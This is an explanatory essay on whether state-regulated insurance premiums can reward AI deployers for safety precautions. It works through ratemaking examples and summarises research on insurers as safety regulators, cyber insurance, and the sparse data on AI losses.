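# Whether regulated insurance prices can reward safer use of AI

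## How a premium can reward safety, and how regulation changes it

Insurance is a contract in which a buyer pays a fixed sum, the premium, and an insurer promises to pay for certain losses if they happen. Firms buy it against fires, thefts, staff injuries and customer lawsuits. Using artificial intelligence can lead to the same kinds of losses. For example, a clinic's triage software may send home a patient who needed surgery, or a shop's chatbot may promise refunds that the shop never offered. A business or person that uses an AI system in its own activities is called an AI deployer, to distinguish it from the company that built the system.

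Insurers charge more to buyers they expect to cost more, and some people hope that this will make AI deployers more careful. A deployer that has a person check its system's riskier decisions should have fewer claims, so its insurer can charge it less, and the saving may persuade other deployers to do the same. How well this works depends on the safety signal, which is the difference in premium between a buyer who takes a precaution and an otherwise identical buyer who does not. A firm that considers only money will take the precaution if the safety signal is larger than the precaution's yearly cost. But in many American states insurers cannot set that difference freely, because public officials approve premiums, cap them or reduce the differences between them.

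The safety signal matters partly because insurance without it makes people less careful. A firm has less reason to prevent accidents when an insurer pays for them, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Rate Regulation, Safety Incentives, and Loss Growth in Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Harrington and Danzon, 2000) explains that prices that follow expected claims let firms shed risk and still give them a reason to prevent losses. No insurer can track a buyer's behaviour perfectly, so some moral hazard always remains.

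### What goes into a premium

An insurer may not learn what a policy cost until years after selling it, so it has to estimate the expected loss, which is the average amount it expects to pay in claims on the policy. It then adds a loading for expenses and profit.

*Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries (the people who calculate insurance prices), gives an example in which an insurer expects to spend $180 per policy on claims and on settling them. Issuing the policy costs a fixed $20. Commissions, taxes and similar expenses take 15% of the premium, and the insurer wants 5% of the premium as profit. The premium must therefore be ($180 + $20) ÷ (1 − 0.15 − 0.05), or $250.

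Dividing by 0.80 is the same as multiplying by 1.25, so each extra dollar of expected loss adds $1.25 to the premium. The fixed $20 is the same for every buyer, so it does not affect the difference between their premiums. An insurer that prices this way and is free to set its own prices should therefore lower the premium by $1.25 for every dollar by which a precaution reduces the expected loss.

Grace (2025), in *Price Regulation and Its Effects on Insurance Markets*, adds two more costs, reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) and the capital that an insurer holds against a bad year. The charge for capital rises when losses are hard to predict, as they probably are for a technology with a short claims history. If the insurer sets that charge as a percentage of expected loss, it strengthens the safety signal by widening the gap between careful and careless buyers' premiums,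 while a flat charge leaves the gap unchanged.

For most policies, the insurer doesn't repeat this calculation. It sets a base rate for one standard kind of buyer, then applies a multiplier for each rating factor, which is a fact about the buyer that raises or lowers the premium. Werner and Modlin's imaginary home insurer has a base rate of $500. It multiplies this by 1.54 for a house insured for $425,000, then by 0.80 if the owner is in its best tier or 1.45 if the owner is in its worst. With everything else standard, the owner pays $616 or about $1,117 before a small fee. The gap of roughly $500 depends on the base rate as much as on the multipliers, so halving the base rate alone would halve the gap.

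Insurers take this trouble because buyers often know more about their own risk than insurers do. *The Causes and Consequences of Rate Regulation in the Auto Insurance Industry* (Jaffee and Russell, 1998) reviews the theory of this problem. For example, a deployer knows whether anyone reads the AI system's error logs, but its insurer may not. If everyone pays a similar price, riskier buyers tend to buy more cover and safer ones less. This adverse selection raises the average claim and therefore the price, which drives away more of the safer buyers.

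Commercial insurers have two further ways to tell buyers apart. One is experience rating, which adjusts a buyer's premium according to its own past claims. The best-documented version is in workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work, and NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* describes how it works in most American states. NCCI, which collects the industry's data, compares an employer's claims, usually over three years, with those of similar employers, and turns the result into a multiplier above or below 1.00. Claims affect the multiplier only after a delay, so the one for a policy starting in January 2021 is generally based on the policies of 2017, 2018 and 2019. The formula gives more weight to the number of accidents than to the cost of each, so ten claims of $5,000 raise the multiplier more than one claim of $50,000. A small employer's own record counts for less than a large employer's,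 and the smallest employers do not qualify for experience rating.

Schedule rating is based on what an underwriter (the insurer's employee who assesses a buyer) can observe now. Within approved limits, the underwriter gives credits or surcharges for features that neither the buyer's class nor its claims record captures. PCRB's *Schedule Rating*, from Pennsylvania's workers' compensation rating bureau, lists workplace controls and safety programmes as examples. Some plans fix the criteria exactly, while others leave room for the underwriter's judgement. Schedule rating can therefore reward a precaution in the year a firm adopts it, whereas experience rating rewards it only after the firm has had fewer claims.

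### Who approves the price

According to *Efficiency Consequences of Rate Regulation in Insurance Markets* (Tennyson, 2007), American states regulate insurance prices partly out of fear that insurers that pooled their data might charge monopoly prices, and that insurers that did not might undercut one another until some could not pay claims. States have since become more concerned with keeping insurance affordable where the law or a mortgage lender requires people to have it.

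How much say officials have over rates depends on the filing system. Under prior approval, an insurer needs the state's consent before using its rates. Under file-and-use, it must file the rates first but may charge them without waiting for consent, though the regulator can later make it withdraw them. Under use-and-file, it may charge the rates first and file them afterwards. A state may use different systems for different kinds of insurance. NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), a chart from the state regulators' national association, shows that Kansas requires prior approval for workers' compensation, uses file-and-use for household policies, and requires no filing for large commercial buyers. NCOIL (2026), an organisation of state lawmakers who deal with insurance, re-adopted a model bill in July that would end rate filing for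 commercial policies in general.

Surplus lines insurance is mostly exempt from rate approval. States let insurers they have not licensed sell it for risks that are hard to place. An AI deployer's policy could fall under any of these arrangements, depending on the deployer's size and the kind of loss.

### Suppression, compression and bans

A regulator with power over rates can use it in different ways. One is rate suppression, which holds the general level of premiums below the cost of cover. Grace gives a possible example: in 2023 the agency that recommends car insurance rates in North Carolina asked for an increase of 28.4%, and the commissioner approved 4.5% in each of two years. But the requested increase may not match the actual rise in costs, and Grace was writing for an insurers' trade association. In Grace's figures for 2023, car insurers raised rates by less than their actuaries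 recommended both in states that require prior approval of rates and in states that don't, and the average gap was larger in the latter. Competition also holds prices down, so a gap between the recommended increase and the final one does not prove suppression.

Rate compression narrows the gap between the premiums of riskier and safer buyers. Jaffee and Russell cite a study of Massachusetts car insurance in which expected claims for the most expensive class of drivers were 4.4 times those for the least expensive, but premiums were only 3 times as high. Between territories, costs differed by a factor of 2.7 and premiums by a factor of 2.

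A rating-factor ban forbids insurers from using a particular fact to set premiums. Under Proposition 103, which California's voters passed in 1988, car insurers could use a driver's record, yearly mileage and years of experience, but needed the commissioner's consent to use anything else, including age, sex and place of residence. Jaffee and Russell call this kind of rule "compression". Tennyson uses the word only for the narrowing of prices, which is clearer because a regulator can cap the difference between two buyers' premiums without banning any fact, and insurers barred from using one fact may still charge very different prices based on others.

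Any of these limits can leave some buyers paying less than they cost to insure, and insurers would rather not sell to them. The usual remedy is a residual market, a last-resort insurer or pool that covers buyers whom ordinary insurers decline, generally at regulated prices. In the common form for workers' compensation, which Harrington and Danzon describe, the state's scheme assigns each declined employer to an insurer that issues the policy and handles the claims for a fee. If the pool loses money, all the insurers in the state share the deficit in proportion to their ordinary business, and they can cover it only by charging their other customers more or by drawing on their own capital. When they charge customers more, careful buyers help pay for careless ones, even if no regulator has changed the careful buyers' prices.

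### One firm, five prices

An example shows how these limits differ. Suppose an AI deployer has an expected loss of $100,000 a year, and a precaution costing $24,000 a year would cut it to $70,000. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $30,000 of expected losses, which is more than it costs. Suppose also that the free premium is 1.25 times the expected loss, and that half the insured firms take the precaution. The multiplier comes from Werner and Modlin's example, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

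| | Without the precaution | With it | Safety signal | After paying $24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free premium | $125,000 | $87,500 | $37,500 | +$13,500 |
| All rates suppressed by 20% | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 | +$6,000 |
| Gap compressed to 20% | $115,900 | $96,600 | $19,300 | −$4,700 |
| Precaution banned as a rating factor | $106,250 | $106,250 | none at first | −$24,000 at first |
| No insurance (expected loss) | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 (loss avoided) | +$6,000 |

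If all rates are 20% lower, the safety signal also shrinks by 20%, and the firm still takes the precaution. Harrington and Danzon describe the same effect in experience rating, where the percentage credits and surcharges stay the same but apply to a lower rate, so each is smaller in dollars. In this example, the regulator would have to cut rates by 36% before the safety signal fell to $24,000.

The insurer starts losing money much sooner. At 20% its premiums only cover the claims it expects to pay, so if commissions and taxes still take 15% of the premium, it loses $15,000 on each careless firm and $10,500 on each careful one. Werner and Modlin note that insurers who cannot get the rates they need turn to other remedies, such as stricter rules about whom they accept. Harrington and Danzon add that these insurers may spend less on helping customers prevent losses, and they find signs that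 suppression raised workers' compensation losses in the 1980s. So a suppressed premium can still reward care, provided that an insurer is willing to sell the policy.

Suppose the regulator instead leaves the general level of rates alone but limits the higher premium to 20% above the lower one. In the free market the gap was 43%. To collect the same total from the two kinds of firm, the insurer must charge each careful firm about $9,100 more than before and each careless firm about $9,100 less. The safety signal falls to $19,300, and the precaution no longer pays. This result depends little on the assumption of equal numbers, because the signal under this rule stays between about $17,500 and $20,800 whatever the mix of firms. To bring it back to $24,000, the regulator would have to allow a gap of a little over 25%.

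Unlike suppression, compression leaves the insurer's total income intact, but it removes the buyer's reason to take care. If the careful firms make the same calculation and drop the precaution, every firm has an expected loss of $100,000 and the insurer must charge each of them $125,000. That is more than the careless firms were previously paying under the rule meant to help them.

This also causes some trouble for the insurer, because the two kinds of customer are no longer equally attractive. After the same 15% in commissions and taxes, it makes about $12,100 on each careful firm and loses about $1,500 on each careless one. It therefore has a reason to turn careless firms away, which is how firms end up in a residual market.

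A ban on using the precaution as a rating factor goes further. Both firms then pay $106,250, so the safety signal is zero. The insurer may still be able to use experience rating, in which case the careful firm can hope for a lower premium once its claims record improves. Suppose the insurer follows the workers' compensation timetable and the firm starts the precaution in January 2027. The 2027 policy year first counts at the January 2029 renewal, alongside two years from before the change. If the insurer gave full weight to the firm's own record, the expected saving would be $12,500 in 2029, $25,000 in 2030 and the full $37,500 a year from 2031. By the end of 2030 the firm would have spent $96,000 and saved $37,500, and it would not recover its outlay until 2035. If its own record received less than 64% weight, it would never recover the outlay, and insurers give less weight to the records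 of smaller firms than to those of larger ones.

Past claims also reveal little about a firm's safety when the harm is rare and large. Say the $100,000 of expected loss is a 10% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, and the precaution cuts the chance to 7%. Over three years, the careless firm has a 73% chance of having no claims and the careful firm has an 80% chance, so an insurer that looks only at past claims can barely tell them apart. If a claim does come, a formula like NCCI's counts it only up to a limit. In NCCI's illustration, a $500,000 claim counts as $250,000.

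A firm that buys no insurance and can pay its own losses takes the precaution, because it keeps the whole $30,000 that the precaution saves. An unregulated premium gives the firm a stronger incentive, $37,500, because the loading shrinks along with the expected loss. But the compressed premium gives it a weaker incentive than having no insurance, as would any suppression of more than 20%.

Ability to pay matters here because, as Harrington and Danzon point out, limited wealth and limited liability also dilute the incentive to prevent losses, since a firm cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a deployer facing the same $1 million claim has only $500,000. Cutting the chance of the claim by three percentage points is worth $15,000 a year to that firm, so without insurance it will not spend $24,000 on the precaution. It would need at least $800,000 at stake to do so. Even the compressed premium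 gives such a firm a slightly stronger reason for care than going uninsured does. If the precaution cost $17,000, the firm would take it to save $19,300 on its premium, but not to protect its own $500,000.

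## The case that insurers can make AI deployers safer

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause, like the deployer with $500,000 that faces a $1 million claim. An insurer that would have to pay the whole $1 million has more incentive than the firm to prevent the accident, and it can give the firm some of that incentive by charging lower premiums if the firm takes precautions. Some legal scholars go further and argue that insurers can act as private safety regulators for many kinds of firms.

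*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers could regulate safety better than the state in several areas. Regulating safety requires knowing which precautions work, whether people take them, and how much harm follows when they don't. Insurers already gather much of this information to set premiums and settle claims. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue add that insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, while officials' pay does not depend on how well they regulate.

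*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) sorts the ways insurers reduce risk into seven kinds, and risk-based pricing is one of them. An insurer can also use a deductible to make the buyer pay part of each loss, refuse cover to a firm that lacks certain safeguards, inspect the firm during the policy, give it advice, or decline a claim when the firm has broken the policy's terms. Some insurers also pay for safety research. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal government did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. A limit on rates does not stop an insurer from inspecting a customer or insisting on a safeguard, though it may leave the insurer with less money to do so.

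Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out on any claim it prevents. This gives it a reason to reduce risk, even though risk brings it customers. Lower risk also makes cover cheaper and so easier to sell, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

### When an insured firm is safer than an uninsured one

Insurance also creates moral hazard, so it makes policyholders safer only if insurers' efforts more than make up for the carelessness that their policies encourage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this happens. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI systems, but he finished the research before joining and the company did not fund it.

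Trout's model starts in an ideal world without insurance, where managers are rational and courts make a firm pay for the harm it causes. The firm adds precautions until another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of harm, and no insurer could improve on that level of care. Trout then adds background distortions, which usually make real firms less careful. A firm may be judgment-proof or expect a government bailout, or its managers may care most about this year's profit and be too optimistic about disasters that have never happened to them. Next, the firm buys insurance, and moral hazard reduces its care further, with a larger reduction if the policy covers more. Finally, the insurer tries to bring the firm's care back up.

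Suppose, with made-up figures, that a firm ought to spend $100,000 a year on checking its AI system, but distortions leave it spending $60,000, and insurance on its own would cut this to $40,000. If the insurer's discounts and inspections then raise spending to $75,000, the firm is safer with insurance than without it, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. If they raise it only to $50,000, they reverse part of the drop, but the firm is still less careful than when it was uninsured. If the firm had been spending the full $100,000 before buying insurance, the insurer could at best reverse the drop its own policy caused. Insurers can therefore improve safety most where firms were already taking far too little care.

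Insurance turns a judgment-proof firm's rare loss, much of which would fall on the victims, into a yearly premium that the firm has to pay itself. But such a firm has little reason to insure against debts it would escape through bankruptcy, so Trout thinks insurance should be compulsory in these cases. He cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that a requirement can work. However, a firm with few assets may spend more freely on safety, since the money might otherwise go to the people it injures. This effect weakens as accidents become rarer, so it does little to prevent the worst disasters.

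Trout then asks which accidents firms have too little reason to prevent. Customers can go elsewhere if a product has a bad safety record, so companies have commercial reasons to protect them even when courts do little, but bystanders have no such leverage. Firms also learn from small, frequent accidents, but they may go decades without one that costs more than $100 million. He concludes that insurers could help most with catastrophic accidents to third parties, and much less with product accidents or small, frequent ones.

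The evidence on pollution that Trout (2026) cites in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* roughly fits this. Insurance against frequent minor pollution sometimes seems to have made firms more careless, while cover for oil spills or leaking storage tanks seems to have made them safer. He also cites nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants, and sets premiums partly according to what its inspectors find. According to Trout, insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor runs. This turned out to be roughly right, while the latest government report at the time had said one in 20,000. But nuclear plants also have a dedicated federal regulator, so it is hard to know how much of their safety record is due to insurers. Most of Trout's case rests on economic theory, and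 he does not try to estimate how large the effects are.

### Developers and deployers

Trout applies the model to frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Several of the distortions he finds there have no obvious counterpart among AI deployers, such as a chain of clinics that buys triage software. Developers are racing one another for a market that may reward only the winner. They spend too little on safety research because rivals can use the results, and a disaster at one company would hurt the reputation of all of them.

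The judgment-proof problem, however, probably applies better to deployers than to developers. Trout asks whether leading developers could pay $20 billion in damages, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover. In 2025, he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but that several of the start-ups probably could not. Many deployers would go bankrupt over a far smaller sum. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues suggest in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024) that compulsory insurance for developers or deployers would at least guarantee victims some compensation.

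It is more doubtful that insurers would make much effort to improve deployers' safety. A small policy brings in too little money to justify inspecting the firm. People in the industry told Trout that policies of more than about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. A dental practice with a booking chatbot will probably get a standard policy and perhaps a questionnaire.

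This is one reason Trout argues against a broad insurance mandate that would cover many developers and deployers, require only about $100 million of cover, and let insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers competing for this business would mostly wait for claims before working out the risk. The largest companies would use captives, insurers that a company owns and that cover only that company, so no outsider would be checking on those companies.

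Trout would instead require only a few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need cover of about $2 billion or more, from an insurer that has a strong credit rating and is not a captive. The policy could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would sell much more than $500 million of such cover. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators have done. He says nearly all the prominent cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. If the developers failed to agree, the government could make insurers offer the cover jointly through a pool.

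Either way there would probably be only one insurer, which Trout considers an advantage. When insurers compete, one that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that can now offer a lower price.

So Trout's preferred scheme does not cover ordinary deployers at all, which makes his work awkward to cite in support of insuring them. The exclusion also suggests that he was not simply arguing for the business of his employer, AIUC, which sells policies of up to $50 million and would probably gain customers from the broad requirement he rejects.

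Trout thinks crude pricing can help. Insurers who cannot tell careful firms from careless ones can still charge by size, industry and how much a firm uses AI. If a premium doubles when a firm's system handles twice as many cases, the firm has some reason to ask whether the extra cases are worth automating. The premium still wouldn't reward the firm for having a person check those cases.

An insurer can also make a precaution a condition of cover. Gregory Allen stresses this in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argues that insurance is already the most important regulator of how American businesses use AI, because many of them will not do what they cannot insure. His main precedent is fire safety. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection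 Association in 1896, and it still drafts model safety codes. Insurers take into account how strictly each community enforces these codes, but the codes have legal force only where state or local governments adopt them, as they usually do.

Something similar has started on a small scale in AI. AIUC sells cover only to firms that meet its own standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and outside evaluators test them every quarter. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that this links safeguards to sales, because small AI vendors need insurance to win contracts with large companies. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC. The arrangement puts pressure on vendors and could protect deployers that buy from them, but it gives deployers no reason to use the systems carefully.

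Allen admits that most of the market is instead "regulating by withdrawal", with many insurers seeking permission to exclude AI losses rather than setting conditions for covering them. He also says that most existing business policies still seem to cover AI, so his claim that insurance governs its use is partly a forecast. He says insurers are withdrawing because they cannot see how customers use AI, and he wants governments to license independent bodies to check. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this proposal, paid for his research.

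### Why insurers need the courts

A liability insurer cares about the harm its customer causes only if someone can make the customer pay for it. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to a group advising California on AI. A company that never expects to pay for injuring people has no reason to insure against doing so. Requiring it to buy insurance by law would not solve the problem, because the premium would depend on claims rather than harm.

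The $24,000 precaution in the earlier example cuts the firm's expected loss from $100,000 to $70,000. If courts made the firm pay for only half of the harm, its insurer would expect claims of $50,000 without the precaution and $35,000 with it. At 1.25 times expected claims, the premium would fall by $18,750, which is not enough to pay for the precaution, even without price regulation.

AI deployers may face more liability than developers, relative to what they can control. Allen's CSIS report describes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit what OpenAI owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, with exceptions such as some copyright claims. If a system gives dangerous advice, the firm that used it may bear most of the cost. The firm's insurer can reward it for choosing a safer system or supervising the system better, but neither the insurer nor the firm can fix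 the system itself.

Insurers can also reduce liability without reducing harm when winning lawsuits is cheaper than preventing accidents. Trout gives an example that counts against his own preference for a single insurer. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may gain by keeping standards low. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. His model is workers' compensation. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and Trout notes that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also improved over those years, so it is unclear from this figure how much of the decline insurers caused.

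### Who sets the price

Where this case relies on premiums, it assumes that insurers are allowed to charge premiums that match their estimates of risk. Trout discusses competition between insurers, monopoly, and the cycle in which premiums rise and fall, but his account of how insurance markets affect safety leaves out rate approval. In his footnotes he describes insurance as a mature industry "whose regulation is more or less a solved problem", and gives this as a reason to prefer insurance to newer proposals for regulating AI through markets.

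That is a fair description of the rules that keep insurers solvent, which Trout cites when he praises insurance regulation elsewhere. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year of reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. Whether insurers may charge a particular customer less is a separate question, and Trout's notes suggest that it is far from settled. He writes that insurers first used computer models of catastrophes in surplus lines, and that regulators of ordinary insurance are only now coming to accept them. One of his examples is California, which was still working on rules for wildfire models in 2024. Insurers with few AI claims to learn from would also need models of some kind. Trout also notes that captives save companies money partly because captives have fewer rates to file.

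In another footnote, Trout suggests, with an "if I'm not mistaken", that an insurer could set a firm's premium too high or too low without causing moral hazard, so long as the premium still fell by the right amount when the firm took more care. He is writing about insurers' own errors, but the point also applies to regulated prices. If a regulator took $10,000 off every premium, firms would save as much as before by taking more care. A percentage cut, or a rule that narrowed the differences between premiums, would shrink that saving. Trout adds that a wrong price level would still cause adverse selection, which compulsory insurance would prevent.

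Compulsory insurance may lead to more price regulation. Tennyson observed that states worry most about affordability where people have to buy cover. Few voters would mind if a handful of frontier developers paid high premiums, but more would object if every clinic and shop that uses AI had to buy cover. The insurers' pool that Trout proposes as a fallback would also need regulators' approval, and it looks much like a residual market, where officials usually control the price. He expects its premiums to be high, which officials might not allow.

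Allen suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to charge less for AI systems that a recognised body has certified. Under prior approval, a commissioner could also refuse such a discount, or approve one too small to cover the cost of the certificate.

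## The case that premiums would say little about safety even if insurers were free

Trout was replying to two American academics, the insurance-law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff. They doubt that insurers will reward the careful use of AI, for reasons unrelated to price regulators. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), they predict that insurers will set AI premiums mainly by a firm's size and industry, because this is cheap and keeps them solvent.

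Schwarcz had made a broader case in 2022 with Kenneth Abraham, another specialist in insurance law. They call the belief that insurers make their customers safer than uninsured firms the "regulation thesis," and they think it is mostly wrong. Trout lists the failures they cite: insurers that did not coordinate with one another, charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and hiding information. Abraham and Schwarcz also object to crediting insurers for repairing damage that insurance itself caused.

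### Why crude prices are enough for an insurer

An insurer can stay in business without knowing which customers will have claims, as long as its total premiums cover its total claims. In the running example, where half the deployers take the $24,000 precaution, the insurer collects the same total whether it charges careless firms $125,000 and careful ones $87,500 or charges every firm $106,250. To set the single price, it only has to know the average loss for firms of that size and trade.

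A rival that could identify the careful firms could offer them $95,000 and win them from insurers charging $106,250. The argument therefore depends on why rivals would not do this, and Schwarcz and Wolff give several reasons. Past losses from AI are few and go out of date quickly. Judging a firm's AI systems takes technical skill that most insurers lack, and insurers chasing customers in a fast-growing market tend not to pay for it. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a companion article by Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), adds that brokers and clients press for light checks, and that an insurer that insists on more may lose the client to a competitor.

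The cost of checking matters most for small buyers. Suppose an insurer gives the lower price only to firms it has inspected, and adds the cost of the inspection, times the usual 1.25, to their premiums. The safety signal is then $37,500 minus that addition, so the precaution stops paying for itself once an inspection costs more than $10,800 a year. That amount might buy a useful audit, but for a firm one-hundredth the size, with every other figure scaled down to match, the limit is $108, which would cover having someone read a questionnaire.

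Even an insurer that paid to find out which safeguards work would have trouble keeping the knowledge to itself. Brokers see its questionnaire and discounts, and in states where it has to file its rates, competitors can often read the filing. A mutual would get around this by sharing the cost among its members. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one for frontier developers that would pool safety research. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and it would be much harder to organise the clinics, shops and law firms that use their systems.

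Insurers also have to decide which safeguards to reward. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make AI safer, beyond general support for audits, transparency, testing and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults). An insurer that lowered premiums for the wrong safeguard would lose income without preventing any claims. If insurers respond to these problems by ignoring safeguards, firms will learn that spending on safety does not lower their premiums.

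Schwarcz and Wolff allow some exceptions. They think insurers may be able to price self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. They also note that a few insurers have guaranteed the performance of AI systems in narrow uses for years. They are more doubtful about chatbots that give bad advice and agents that send money to the wrong place, which are closer to what most deployers use.

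### What happened in cyber insurance

The main evidence offered for this view is cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. In 2002 California became the first American state to require companies to report breaches of personal information. Customers who learned of a breach could sue, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs.

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss how to expand this market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and offer discounts to firms that adopted them. Insurers renew policies every year, so they could also update their demands faster than a government could pass rules.

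The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff say the discounts never spread good security in this way. Insurers sent applicants long questionnaires asking, for example, whether they used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because insurers couldn't measure security well, most priced by revenue and industry.

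Insurers' own claims records taught them less than officials had expected. The lawyers whom insurers supplied after a breach sometimes did not want a written record of which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff obtained it. A wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but it had not taken effect when Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in late 2025.

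In *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) examined the pricing formulas that American insurers had filed with state regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected loss. Others adjusted that rate for the firm's revenue and industry, and the more elaborate formulas also used answers from a security questionnaire, so better security did lower the price at some insurers. But the questionnaires contained few questions about the security of a firm's suppliers, where many breaches begin.

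Household policies reward precautions even less. In *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, Jain, Hrle and Woods studied home and cyber policies sold to individuals in the United States and Britain. The median cyber policy cost $99 a year, and its price depended mostly on the maximum payout. They found no sign of discounts for antivirus software or multi-factor authentication. A $99 premium leaves an insurer little money to check precautions, so the result may reflect the small size of these policies more than cyber insurance in general.

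Insurers have become stricter since the ransomware wave. Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year instead of relying only on an annual form, and that they agree on requiring controls such as multi-factor authentication and software that detects intrusions on individual computers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers impose such requirements, but say insurers lack good evidence about which ones work best.

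None of these papers measures how much the requirements reduced breaches. A firm that needs insurance to win contracts will probably do what the insurer requires, even if its premium stays the same. But unlike a discount for better safeguards, a requirement does not reward a firm for exceeding it. The recent history is therefore decent evidence that insurers can make customers adopt a few well-understood safeguards, but much weaker evidence that they can set premiums according to how careful a customer is.

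Cyber insurance became a large business despite its crude prices. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, put it at $16.6 billion in the United States and expect cover for AI to grow in the same way. This is compatible with the position Abraham took with Schwarcz in 2022, because insurers may sell plenty of AI cover without making anyone safer.

### What insurers know about AI losses

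Insurers cannot yet learn much about AI deployers from past losses. Sasha Romanosky, who led the cyber study, and Celine Robinson published a RAND report on AI in September 2026. According to *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026), they examined 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. Of the incidents, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of the lawsuits, 150 (60%) were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

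Neither group is much use to an insurer assessing a clinic that relies on faulty triage software. The remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits cover everything else that can go wrong, in every industry, and some of those lawsuits are against developers. In its summary for insurance brokers, *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) says that clients who deploy AI "barely register in the data yet".

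In the running example, the precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million claim from 10% to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, an insurer would need a year of records from about 1,350 firms with the precaution and 1,350 without it. Those firms would have about 230 claims in total, and the insurer would have to know which firms had taken the precaution. By the time it had collected these records, many of the firms would probably be using a different AI system.

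Larger collections of incidents exist. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 and records which organisation provided or deployed the system in each, so an insurer can at least identify the deployers. But to work out how often deployers have accidents, the insurer also needs to know how many similar firms used similar systems without one. Public lists also miss incidents that companies keep quiet. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which reduced 1,123 incidents to 480 by removing scams, copyright disputes and other less relevant cases, warns that its sample covers only failures the public could see.

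A public incident may also never cost an insurer anything. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares recorded incidents with US federal court opinions. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the incidents, but no category of court opinion clearly corresponds to them. Discrimination and unequal performance account for about 15% of incidents, while the nearest category of opinions accounts for under 5%. Opinions leave out cases that settle early, so the gap between incidents and claims may be smaller. A liability insurer that based its prices on incident lists would still be using a different set of harms from the one it pays for.

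Insurers' own claims files should be a better source, but few insurers have organised them to measure AI risk. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz, a large German insurer, thinks this is partly because insurers file many AI losses under cyber, product liability or directors' liability. Most insurers cannot yet track AI's part in a claim, and employees who use AI tools without permission leave little record of it.

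Most of this cover is in ordinary policies that do not mention AI. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, AIUC estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent" in this way and "largely unpriced". AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but RAND also found that insurers who say nothing about AI are the largest group. A firm with silent cover gets no discount for supervising its AI, because the insurer has not considered the AI.

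### From test scores to claims

Insurers could test AI systems instead of waiting for claims. In *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, Dawson and Wahl (2026) argue that underwriters can use evaluations and evidence of good governance to create a financial incentive for AI safety. Their company, Armilla, sells AI insurance on this basis. In a piece published by CSIS, Allen similarly argues that auditable standards would replace guesswork with engineering.

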